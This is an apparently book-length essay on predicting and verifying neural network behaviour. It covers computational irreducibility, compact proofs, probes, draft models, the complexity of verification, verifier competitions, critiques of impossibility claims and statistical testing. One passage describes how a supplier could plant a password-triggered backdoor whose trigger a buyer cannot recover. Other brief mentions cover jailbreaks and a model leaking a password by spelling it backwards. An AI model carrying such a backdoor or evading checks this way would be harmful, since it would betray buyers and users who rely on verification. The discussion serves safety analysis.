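Finding out what a trained network does with one prompt takes only a moderate amount of computation. In a forward pass, the computer uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, or about two operations per weight. Many large language models use only some of their weights, called the *active* parameters, for any one token. Mistral Large 4, a model from October 2026, has 49 billion active parameters, so it needs about 10¹¹ operations per token. A prompt of 500 tokens with an answer of the same length takes about 10¹⁴ operations. A modern data-centre chip can do around 10¹⁵ a second, so the arithmetic alone would take about a tenth of a second. In practice it takes longer, mostly because the chip has to keep fetching weights from memory.

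A developer who wants to know how the model will answer a given prompt can run it before release and read the answer. If the model picks its tokens at random, the developer needs several runs to see the range of answers. Running the model doesn't help with prompts nobody has thought of yet, and it is slow when there are many prompts to check. A better method of prediction would have to take less computation than running the network, or cover many prompts at once.

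The same trained network can be hard to predict on one prompt and easy to predict on another. A system is irreducible if there is no shortcut to its later states. Irreducibility is therefore about how the computation needed for prediction grows with the number of steps. A single forward pass has a fixed number of steps, but an answer can be of any length. Suppose a user asks a model to write out the first hundred rows of Rule 30, and it does so without a mistake. A fast general method for predicting the last line of such answers would also be a shortcut for Rule 30, and nobody knows one. If the user instead asks for 17 × 24, a competent model will answer 408, and anyone can predict that with one multiplication on a pocket calculator. The multiplication is a shortcut, although trusting it depends on earlier tests that showed the model to be good at arithmetic.

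### The case that running is the only way

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a paradox. Researchers know every weight of a network and can compute its output for any input, yet this doesn't obviously let them predict what the network will do in general. Some writers think it never will.

Wolfram argued in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024) that training tends to produce irreducible computation. He studied a much simpler system than a neural network, which he called a rule array. Like his elementary cellular automata, it is a row of cells that changes step by step, but each cell at each step can follow either of two rules. These choices of rule correspond to a network's weights. In one experiment the rules were 4 and 146, and the goal was a pattern that starts from one live cell and survives for exactly 50 steps. To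 train the array, a program repeatedly switched the rule at one random place and kept the switch unless it made the result worse.

The program reached the goal. A designer could do so by using Rule 4, which keeps a lone live cell alive forever, everywhere except at one place, where Rule 146 would kill the cell at the right moment. Training usually didn't find this solution. Most of the arrays it found produced complicated patterns with no mechanism that Wolfram could identify. He then trained arrays to compute a simple mathematical function, which took 50,000 random changes, and got the same kind of result.

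Wolfram concluded that training picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results, rather than building structured mechanisms. In his view, a system has to be computationally reducible for people to predict what it will do, and a reducible system can't use the full power of computation.

Wolfram's experiments show that training can find messy solutions where tidy ones exist, but not that the messy ones are irreducible. A complicated appearance is weak evidence of irreducibility, since Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simple coarse rule behind the random-looking patterns of Rule 146. Wolfram holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", and gives the smooth curves that large networks trace during training as an example. But he doubts that the predictable features will be ones people care about.

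Some AI safety researchers reach a similar conclusion from biology. They argue that a large network, like an ecosystem or a brain, develops gradually rather than from a blueprint. Biologists often know the parts of such systems well and still can't predict how the whole will respond to something new. These researchers infer that the most efficient way to predict an advanced AI agent is to run it in the exact environment where it will work, and that studying its internal values is unlikely to improve on this. They have more hope for coarse measures, such as restricting what the agent can do. For example, we don't need to understand an assistant's weights to know that it won't send emails if it has no means of sending them. But the comparison with biology is an analogy, and nobody has proved that predicting a trained network takes as much computation as running it.

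In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the policy writer Dean Ball applies the idea to regulation. A US Senate policy document had suggested requiring some high-risk uses of AI to be explainable. Ball replies that networks are *emergent orders*, organised systems that nobody designed, and that such systems are nearly always inscrutable. He expects engineers to make networks fairly, perhaps very, predictable, but never perfectly so, and he thinks rules demanding perfect explanations will age badly.

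His advice seems sensible, but whether anyone designed a system has little to do with whether it is reducible. Ball counts crystals among the emergent orders, yet it is easy to predict that table salt will form cubes. Rule 30 can be written in one line, but nobody knows a shortcut for computing its centre column. Regulators also rarely need perfect prediction. Inspectors approve dams even though nobody can predict where every drop of water will go when the gates open.

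*AI and World Models* (2026) makes the strongest claim of this kind, that the only way to predict a network's behaviour on certain inputs is to run it on exactly those inputs, and that passing a test shows only that the network passed that test. If this were literally true, training would be useless, because users' prompts nearly always differ from the training examples. Performance on some inputs is evidence about performance on others, although it can mislead.

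*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) cites a "Complexity Gap Theorem", which states that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong on some inputs. This is true almost by definition. If a model's complexity is the length of the shortest program that does the same thing, a much shorter explanation cannot always be right, because it would itself be such a program. The theorem supports the sceptics less than it at first seems to, because it is about the length of descriptions and not the time needed to run them. It also leaves open how many inputs the simple explanation gets wrong and whether they matter. An explanation that only predicts whether an answer will be harmful can ignore most of what the model does.

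### A matter of degree

Critics of the biological argument object that labelling each system reducible or irreducible hides how much easier some systems are to predict than others. They also distinguish predictions that are *guaranteed* to hold in new circumstances from predictions that are *likely* to. Hardly any science outside fundamental physics offers guarantees. Ecologists' coarse models often fail in new conditions, while chemists' models often succeed. Networks are very complicated, like ecosystems, but researchers can repeat experiments on them as often as they like, as they can with chemicals. The critics don't claim to know which similarity will matter more.

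This objection is fair when applied to how people use the word "irreducible" in debates about AI. Zwirn and Delahaye's definition is precise, but nobody has shown that a trained network satisfies it, and a network that doesn't could still take far too much computation to predict. Instead of whether a network meets the definition, an engineer would learn more from which feature of its behaviour someone has predicted, how accurately, and how much computation the prediction took compared with running the network. Researchers have reported such results for several methods.

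### Proofs from the weights

One method uses an understanding of how a network works to prove facts about its behaviour on all inputs at once. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were single-layer versions of the *transformer*, the design behind most language models. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so the researchers could try them all. This took about 2⁴⁷ operations per network and showed that the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

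The researchers worked out from the weights how the networks find the largest number. A network gives each of the four numbers a share of the influence over its output, and each number's share is about 3.4 times that of a number one smaller. If the numbers are 10, 50, 52 and 20, then 52 gets nearly twelve times the share of 50 and about 92 per cent of the total. Even if the other three numbers are each only one less, the largest gets just over half. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their shares, which makes the largest number its answer.

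This explanation makes it possible to check many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues proved that a network of this type gets an input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right. For the input 10, 50, 52, 20, the simpler inputs all end in 20 and contain 52 and at most one of 10 and 50. Many sequences share the same simpler inputs, so the number of cases falls from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³. The resulting proof needed about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than running the network on every input, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent.

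A still shorter proof needed only 2²¹ operations, but it guaranteed an accuracy of just 70.2 per cent. It saved work by replacing parts of the network with approximations, and a proof must allow for the worst way their errors could combine. If ten parts each contribute an error of 1 in a random direction, the total is typically about 3, but the proof has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing a proof, and some guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent. They regard these accumulating errors as a key challenge for extending the method, and suspect that people may often be unable to give a short reason why the errors in a real network don't accumulate.

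The proofs predict one coarse feature, the share of inputs that the network gets right. They take much less computation than running the network on every input, but much more than running it on one. Researchers can also use proofs to grade explanations of how a network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a way to turn any proposed explanation into a guarantee about the network's accuracy. For a given length of proof, a better explanation gives a guarantee closer to the true accuracy.

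Until recently, someone had to write such a proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to generate one automatically. A *crosscoder* is a second network trained to describe the numbers in every layer of the first as combinations of a limited set of *features*, which researchers hope correspond to recognisable concepts. The proof starts with the error in the crosscoder's description of the first layer and works forward. At each layer, the existing error can grow by at most a known factor, and the layer adds a new error. If every layer could double the error, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers.

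The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, which is about 1,500 times smaller than the active part of Mistral Large 4. They got a meaningful guarantee for a single layer of one type, but the guarantee for the whole model ruled nothing out, and they say that the procedure is not yet practical for large models. Much of the error came from features that act on the same unit at once. In an ordinary crosscoder, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved about 10 per cent of the layer's performance. When the researchers trained the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps, the figure rose to about 60 per cent, but the description became somewhat less accurate. Two years after the first compact proofs, the method worked for complete networks only when they were tiny.

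### Averages without samples

Someone who doesn't need a guarantee can avoid the problem of worst-case errors. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output over random inputs without running it. Suppose a unit's total input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit passes on positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Its average output is then 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The formula gives this average exactly, while an estimate from ten thousand random trials would typically be off by about 0.006.

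A whole network is harder to predict because the units in a layer vary together and their totals are not exactly normally distributed. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and estimates how each layer changes the units' averages, spreads and dependencies on one another. Tracking more complicated dependencies makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

Wu and colleagues tested this on networks with 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers (those between the input and the output), sampling would have needed about 1,000 times as much computation to match the best versions of the method. With four, it would have needed 10 to 100 times as much. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The advantage was greatest for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples need, the method estimated the probability of events a hundred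 times too rare to show up reliably in that many samples, with a typical error under 30 per cent.

These networks, however, were untrained and had random weights. Training creates the kind of structure that the method's approximations ignore, and the researchers suspect that extending the method to trained networks will require information about the training process as well as the final weights. They conjecture that, given this information, reasoning about a network's mechanism can always match or beat any other way of estimating such averages. If so, someone could estimate how often one chess program would beat another without having them play. The conjecture is compatible with irreducibility because it concerns averages over many runs, which can be easy to find even when the results of single runs are not, as with Rule 30 from random starting rows.

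### Reading a behaviour before it happens

A network computes many intermediate values, called *activations*, before it produces an answer. A *probe* is a small program that learns from examples to predict something from these values. The network still has to run far enough to compute the values the probe uses, but the probe can make the rest of the run unnecessary.

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) describes probes that use only the activations from the prompt, before the model writes anything. They predicted whether the model would refuse to answer, whether a *jailbreak* (a prompt written to get round its safety training) would succeed, whether the answer would break the required format, and whether the model would be unsure. On 27 text-classification datasets, the probes also predicted the model's answers. Skipping the model's written reasoning when a probe could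 supply the answer made the process 65 per cent faster with little loss of accuracy.

The probe saves more computation when the answer is longer. If a model reads a prompt of 500 tokens and would then write 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the probe needs a fifth of the forward passes. But the researchers also found that longer outputs are harder to predict, so the probe is least reliable where it would save the most. They describe its warnings as high-precision, meaning they are usually right. A precise probe can still miss many cases, and a missed jailbreak matters more to a safety engineer than a false alarm.

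Probes do much worse at predicting exact words. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes trained to predict later tokens of text in a 32-symbol artificial language clearly beat guessing only for the very next token, which a forward pass computes anyway. The experiment was small, and real text may be more predictable. Still, coarse-graining would suggest this contrast. Many different sequences of words count as a refusal, so whether the model will refuse can be settled before the exact words are.

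The experiment also shows that a probe can score highly without revealing much about the model. A powerful enough probe can learn quirks of its training examples or do calculations that the model never does.

Other researchers predict what a model would do if someone ran it again. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) studies models that write long chains of reasoning and predicts, among other things, how consistently a model would answer the same question and how much a change to the input would affect the answer. Measuring these directly takes dozens to hundreds of fresh runs, each thousands of forward passes long. For a model as large as Mistral Large 4, a hundred runs of 3,000 tokens would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations for every question. The researchers instead do the reruns once, on a set of training questions, and train a forecaster to estimate the results for new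 questions from a single run. This saves computation only if the forecaster is used on many questions that resemble those it learned from.

### Small models that imitate large ones

The most direct way to avoid running a large network is to run a smaller one that behaves like it. Companies already do this to speed up language models. A *draft model* learns to predict the next few tokens of a particular large model. The large model can check all of these predictions at once because the draft supplies the earlier tokens that each check depends on. It keeps the predictions before the first one it rejects and continues from there. *Exstill* (2026) cites an estimate that running a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

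Draft models predict exact words, which the probes could not do beyond the next token. They generate the answer token by token, as the large model does, but use less computation per token. In Wolfram's terms this is a superficial speedup, by a constant factor, though a factor of 20 still saves a worthwhile amount of money.

A small model can also take over a whole task. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion weights trained on a larger model's recorded decisions in a working product. The larger model cost between $1.90 and $7.70 per thousand decisions, and the small one between $0.19 and $0.38. The small model also had the highest consistency score, 0.913, of the models that the researchers considered usable. A model with 4 billion weights was slightly faster but produced malformed output. The cost comparison somewhat favors the small model, because it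 sets a supplier's list price for the larger model against the cost of renting a fully occupied chip for the small one. The result also concerns one narrow kind of decision, for which the small model had plenty of examples.

Researchers can also use a small model to decide which runs of a large one would be most informative. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), researchers run a small model once on a large pool of test questions and use its results to choose which questions to give the large model. A model with 7 billion weights worked well for choosing questions for a model ten times its size. The small model saves computation, but the large model still has to answer the chosen questions.

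The same is true of draft models, whose mistakes waste only a little time because the large model checks every token. A safety engineer who studied only the small model would have no such check. The small model would be most reliable on prompts like those it learned from, and a jailbreak is usually unlike any of them. Even so, an engineer could use the small model to look for prompts that might cause harm and then run the large model on each one.

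## Checking a trained network on every possible input

A developer who wants to promise that no prompt will produce a harmful answer has to account for every prompt a user could type. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. Testing a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶. Most possible prompts are gibberish, but excluding them would still leave too many to check. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ prompts left. Excluding gibberish would also leave gaps, because some jailbreaks are strings of nonsense.

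A proof can cover a huge number of inputs without trying any of them, as the proof for seL4 does. *Verifying* a network means either proving that no input in a given set leads to an output in a forbidden set, or finding an input that does. Theorists have worked out how hard this is in the worst case, and engineers have found how far they can get with some real networks.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

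In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verification is hard for networks of *ReLU* units. A ReLU unit with total input *t* outputs ReLU(*t*), which is *t* if *t* is positive and 0 otherwise. Proofs of this kind encode a logic puzzle in a network, so that anyone who could verify the network could also solve the puzzle.

The puzzle, known as *satisfiability*, has a number of variables that can each be 0 or 1, and a list of conditions that each mention three of them. The task is to find values that meet every condition. With variables *A*, *B* and *C*, the conditions might be that at least one of the three is 1, that *A* is 0 or *B* is 1 or *C* is 1, and that at least one of the three is 0. Three units can test these conditions:

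ReLU(1 − *A* − *B* − *C*), ReLU(*A* − *B* − *C*), ReLU(*A* + *B* + *C* − 2)

Each unit outputs 1 if its condition fails and 0 if it holds, so the sum of the outputs is the number of failed conditions. For *A* = 1, *B* = 0, *C* = 0, the sum is 1 because the second condition fails. For *A* = 1, *B* = 1, *C* = 0, the sum is 0, so the puzzle is solved.

The network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, so its output can be 0 even when the puzzle has no solution. For example, if all three variables are 0.5, every unit outputs 0, although 0.5 is not a legal value. To prevent this, the network adds *A* − ReLU(2*A* − 1) to its output, and the same for *B* and *C*. This term is 0 when *A* is 0 or 1 and reaches 0.5 when *A* is 0.5. With these terms, the lowest possible output is 0 if the puzzle has a solution and at least 1 if it has none. A puzzle with 300 variables and 1,200 conditions fits into a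 single layer of 1,800 units.

Satisfiability belongs to *NP*, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution. It is also *NP-complete*, meaning that a program can quickly translate any other question in NP into a satisfiability puzzle. A fast method for any NP-complete question would therefore make every question in NP quick to answer. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

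Deciding whether a ReLU network fails on some input is also NP-complete. The puzzle shows that the problem is at least as hard as any other in NP, and it belongs to NP because one forward pass can confirm a failing input. The opposite problem, deciding whether the network fails on no input, is *coNP-complete*, and there is no known way to prove a yes answer as briefly in every case.

### How a verifier searches

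These questions are hard but decidable. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) translates each ReLU unit into a statement of ordinary arithmetic: either the unit's total input is at most 0 and the output is 0, or the total is positive and the output equals that total. A known algorithm can settle any question made of such statements.

Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network reduces to adding and multiplying by constants, and it is easy to check whether such a formula can reach a forbidden value. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off units, too many to check one by one.

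Verification programs, or *verifiers*, avoid checking most combinations by calculating bounds on the output. Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, the network computes *x* − ReLU(*x*), and outputs above 0.5 are forbidden. A quick bound treats the two terms separately. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −2 and 1, which doesn't rule out a forbidden output. The verifier then considers two cases. If *x* is at most 0, the unit is off and the output is *x*, which is at most 0. If *x* is positive, the unit passes on *x* and the output is exactly 0. Neither case reaches 0.5, so the network is safe.

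The verifier has to split only the units that could be either on or off for the inputs being checked. If the bounds show that a unit's total always lies between −3 and −1, the unit is always off and the verifier can ignore it. A network with thousands of units may have only a few dozen that need splitting for a small set of inputs, and many more for a large set.

### Networks that run in a loop

A neural controller for a car reads the car's position and speed and gives a command, which changes the position and speed it reads next. Its failures may take many steps to develop. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a simple version of such a loop. Their network, which has no more than four units in any layer, takes in four numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs four more, which become its next input. They ask whether any starting point in one region can ever lead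 to a point in another region, which could represent a crash.

The difficulty depends on the number of steps allowed, and theorists measure it relative to the length of the question. A limit of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 marks to write in *unary* but ten digits in *binary*. Bournez and colleagues prove that the question is NP-complete if the limit is in unary. In binary, a short question can ask about an enormous number of steps, and the question becomes *NEXP-complete*. NEXP is like NP but allows exponentially more time to check a proposed solution, and mathematicians have proved that its hardest problems have no fast method. With no limit on steps, the question is undecidable.

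The proof makes the network imitate a Turing machine, storing the tape in the digits of numbers as Moore did with his particle. Binary digits don't work here, because a ReLU network's output can't jump. In binary, 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number but begin with different digits, so reading the first digit would require a jump. Bournez and colleagues write the tape in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 on the tape and the digit 3 for a 1. Numbers that begin with 1 then lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and those that begin with 3 lie between 0.75 and 1. The network can read the digit with

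4 ReLU(*x* − 0.5) − 4 ReLU(*x* − 0.75)

which is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second, and climbs steadily across the gap. To move along the tape, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit it has read.

One of the four numbers holds the tape to the left of the machine's head, another holds the rest of the tape and the machine's internal state, and a third is for intermediate calculations. Bournez and colleagues needed the fourth because a verifier has to consider every point in the starting region, and nearly all of these points contain the digits 0 or 2 and so don't represent a tape. Such a point might enter the forbidden region even if the machine never stops. The fourth number starts at 0 and permanently rises above 0 as soon as the network reads one of these digits, and the forbidden region includes only points where the fourth number is still 0. A starting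 point that represents a tape therefore reaches the forbidden region exactly when the machine stops in a chosen state.

If the machine is universal, the question is undecidable even for a single fixed network, because its starting point can stand for any program.

Like Moore's particle, this network needs exact arithmetic, and a standard 64-bit number holds only about 26 digits in base 4. Real loops also usually have a step limit, so the NP-complete case is the relevant one for them, and it depends less on perfect precision. For networks with several common kinds of smooth unit and up to six units per layer, Bournez and colleagues prove that the question remains NP-complete even if the verifier is allowed to get borderline cases wrong.

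Unlike Bournez and colleagues' network, a good controller also shrinks the differences between states with every step. For example, it steers a car back to the same lane whether the car has drifted left or right. They believe that networks that never increase the distance between two states avoid the two harder cases, but have not proved it.

For controllers like this, a proof about one step can cover every step. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a task of this kind for a small drone. Researchers train the drone's controller along with a function that gives each state of the drone a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If every step from a state in the region lowers this number, the drone can never leave the region, however long it flies. The verifier has to check one step from every state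 in the region, where each state is described by six numbers. The task models the drone's physics with a small network trained to approximate the real motion, so the proof covers that approximation.

### Transformers

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified transformer in which each token copies from the single highest-scoring token, instead of drawing on a weighted mixture of tokens as in a real one. They ask whether the transformer accepts any input at all, which would answer a safety question if "accepts" meant "misbehaves". This problem is *EXPSPACE-complete*, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory exponential in the size of the question. EXPSPACE contains all of NEXP, and its hardest problems, including this one, provably have no fast method.

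A small transformer can check a very long text. In one example from Bergsträßer and colleagues, the input is a row of entries numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, each with a symbol attached. The transformer can check that each number follows from the one before and that neighbouring symbols are allowed to be adjacent. Four binary digits give sixteen entries, but ten give 1,024, so a slightly larger transformer can check a much longer record. They use this to make a transformer check the complete history of a computation. The shortest input that it accepts may then have a length of roughly 2 to the power 2ᴺ, where *N* is related to the transformer's size. For *N* = 10 that is about 10³⁰⁸ tokens, so a tester who tried every input of reasonable length would find none that the transformer accepts.

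Their result holds for arithmetic with a fixed number of digits, as on real chips. For a more standard kind of transformer, Marco Sälzer and colleagues proved that the same sort of question is undecidable with unlimited precision and can be as hard as any problem in NEXP with fixed precision.

All of these results allow inputs of any length, whereas deployed models have a maximum length. If that limit is comparable to the size of the model, a single forward pass can verify a failing prompt, so the question is in NP again. The problem is still hard in the worst case, but the limit rules out failures that begin only after 10³⁰⁸ tokens.

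A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can do more than one that answers at once, and William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in a 2024 paper that its power grows with the number of steps. The text serves as memory. To imitate a Turing machine, the transformer writes down each change to the tape, and to read a cell it looks back for the last change to that cell. Even with a maximum length, a model that may write 100,000 tokens of reasoning can carry out a long computation before it answers, and a verifier has to follow every step.

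### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe in its latest form, held in Lisbon. In 2025, as Kaulen and colleagues report, seven programs competed on 25 sets of problems. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. When programs disagreed, the one that claimed a failure had to produce the failing input. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds with splitting and does most of its work on a graphics chip. The problems included these:

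| Network | Weights | Numbers in the input | What the verifier must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | The estimate changes little when a few sensor readings shift |
| Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | The settings exceed the grid's limits by no more than a tolerance |
| Small transformers that classify images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same when each colour value shifts by up to 1/255 |
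| Generates images of a vehicle at a given distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The distance in the image, as a second network judges it, matches the request |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same when some or all of the pixel values change |

Verifiers can't necessarily solve every problem in a listed set. A program scores nothing when it runs out of time, and the organisers allow at most six hours for a whole set.

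The largest network had 138 million weights, while the active part of Mistral Large 4 is about 350 times larger. The gap is wider for transformers, the type of network that language models use. The image transformers were deliberately cut down to two or three layers, and they label only about 60 per cent of pictures correctly when choosing among ten kinds of object. The only set of language problems uses networks of about 4,000 weights to classify sentences, and each sentence is given to the network as only 30 numbers.

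Verifiers can also be compared by how many inputs they cover. An ordinary digital picture stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a shift of up to 1/255 can raise a value by one, lower it by one or leave it unchanged. A picture with 3,072 values therefore has about 3³⁰⁷², or 10¹⁴⁶⁵, possible versions. A verifier that solves one of the transformer problems within the 100-second limit has covered far more inputs than there are prompts of 100 tokens.

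A verifier can check every slightly altered version of a photograph because the pictures all resemble the original and the network treats most of them in much the same way. The proof doesn't cover other photographs. Prompts don't fall into such groups, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A verifier can cover everything the network might meet only when the input is a few numbers. Katz and colleagues, for example, checked networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. These networks have five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed.

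### From the hardest networks to real ones

NP-completeness describes the hardest networks of each size, and many of these exist only in proofs. Likewise, satisfiability is the original NP-complete problem, yet chip designers routinely use programs that solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables, because those that describe real circuits have a great deal of structure. NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, borrows methods from these programs.

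Nobody knows how much usable structure a trained network has. Bournez and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't by itself explain how verifiers perform on trained networks, and that the computation needed in practice depends on the number of undecided units. Developers can influence that number by training a network to keep its bounds tight as well as to give good answers, as the proposers of the competition's two image transformers did with one of them. Understanding how a network works can also reduce the computation needed, as it did in the compact proofs for tiny transformers.

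The worst case for checking a network matters when someone builds it on purpose. A malicious supplier could make a network that misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret password. The network would store only a scrambled version of the password, made with a function that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. A buyer who studied the weights might notice the mechanism but couldn't find the prompt that triggers it, so the buyer's best response would be to refuse the network.

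### Yao's impossibility claims

Some writers infer from such theorems that nobody can make advanced AI safe. *The Alignment Trap*, a preprint by Yao (2025), offers five arguments for this view, including one about verification. Yao assumes that an AI system can be made to compute any yes-or-no function on a given number of inputs, that someone has supplied a function that says how harmful each output is, and that "safe" means safe on every input. Yao then proves that checking safety is coNP-complete by encoding a logic problem in the system. The conclusion is much like Katz's.

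Yao argues that the worst case is the right standard because a capable AI pursuing the wrong goal would seek out situations where its safeguards fail. That is a reason to care about the worst input to a given system, but the theorem is about the system that is hardest to verify, and an attacker who searches for bad inputs does not make a network harder to verify.

Yao also claims that the result survives if people accept a small rate of failure, but the theorem requires the accepted rate to be lower than the system's lowest possible nonzero rate. If inputs are 100 bits long and equally likely, a single failing input gives a rate of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, so a tolerance below that permits no failures. Yao says that the one-in-a-billion rate demanded of high-stakes systems falls within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system, but that range shrinks as inputs get longer,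 and a rate of 10⁻⁹ is far outside it for 100-bit inputs.

Yao also argues that safe settings of a network's weights take up no volume among all possible settings, so a random choice would never hit one. In the preprint's supporting experiment, Yao sampled 50,000 simple linear systems and found that 0.372 per cent, about 186, met the safety threshold. If safe systems took up no volume, the sample would have contained none.

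In a second preprint, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), Yao claims that any useful network is dense with catastrophic failures. For ReLU networks, Yao treats the boundaries where a unit switches on or off as "catastrophic", and calculates that over 40 per cent of the inputs to a network with 100 units and two input variables are unstable in this sense. But a unit's output changes only slightly at such a boundary. If its total rises from −0.001 to 0.001, its output goes from 0 to 0.001. To show that a boundary is dangerous, Yao would have to show that the outputs on one side of it are harmful, and the paper does not do this. Yao concedes that a random input is unlikely to set off a catastrophe.

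### Writing down what counts as harm

All of these theorems and tools require someone to specify the forbidden outputs first. An engineer can do this for some systems. Power grids, for example, have limits on how much current a line may carry and how far the voltage may vary, and a verifier can check the trained network's predictions against them.

Bollig points out that this is much harder for a network that recognises animals. Verifying its correctness would require a specification of which pictures show a dog and which show a cat, and anyone who could write that down would probably not need the network. Engineers therefore verify other properties, such as that small changes to a picture don't change the label, that a loan decision doesn't depend on the applicant's gender, or that a small network always agrees with a larger one. These properties are useful, but they don't guarantee correct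 labels, since a network that labels every animal a dog would still pass the test for small changes.

For a language model, the forbidden set would have to contain every harmful text. Some of these are easy to define, such as any answer that contains a particular password, but the model might still reveal the password by spelling it backwards or giving one letter per sentence. Other harms depend on facts outside the text, as with the advice on mixing cleaning products, or on who is asking. Young (2025) argues from information theory, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, that any specification of an ambiguous concept like harm must be incomplete. An incomplete specification is still useful, because a proof that a network never does one listed thing holds even if the list omits other harms.

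Another option is to use a second network to define what counts as harmful and to verify the two networks as one. The competition does this with its image generator. Nobody has a formula for how far away a vehicle appears in a picture, so a second network estimates the distance, and the verifier proves that the estimate matches the requested distance. If the second network's estimate is wrong, the proof doesn't catch the error.

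Young proposes limits that physical mechanisms enforce whatever the software does. For example, a lift has a device that clamps the car to its rails if it moves too fast. Its designers had to choose a maximum speed but did not have to define harm. No comparable device could stop an AI assistant from giving dangerous medical advice, because good and bad advice reach the patient in the same way.

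## What running a system in advance can show

No verifier can yet cover every prompt that a large language model might receive, so developers rely mainly on trial runs. They give the model many prompts and use the number of harmful answers to estimate how often users will get one. A trial with no harmful answers is stronger evidence of safety when it includes more prompts and more closely resembles the conditions in which people will use the model.

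### The rule of three

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of prompts, it gets through *n* independent random prompts without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand, a trial of 1,000 prompts has about a 37 per cent chance of producing no failures, so a trial of that size with no failures is poor evidence that the rate is any lower. With 3,000 prompts, the chance of seeing no failures falls to about 5 per cent.

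Statisticians conventionally rule out a failure rate if it would produce a test with no failures less than 5 per cent of the time. After *n* runs with no failures, the highest failure rate *p* they can't rule out is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so *np* must be about −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result called the *rule of three*. If one of the *n* runs fails, the bound is about 4.7/*n*.

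A million tests without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of three in a million, which would mean 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion tests without a failure.

The alarm software that failed in Ohio had run for three million hours without the bug appearing. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a rate as high as one failure every million hours. At that rate, a hundred sites running the software day and night, a total of 876,000 hours a year, could have had a failure almost every year.

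The rule assumes that trials are independent, that they come from the same source as real uses, and that somebody notices every failure. A tester learns little more from a million slight variations on one question than from the question itself. If the person or program marking answers misses half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

### Failure rates too low to test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli worked out what such limits mean for programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. Engineers have often required these systems to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that only just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average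 of 114 years to appear, and one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would have to last about three times as long to show that the system meets the requirement.

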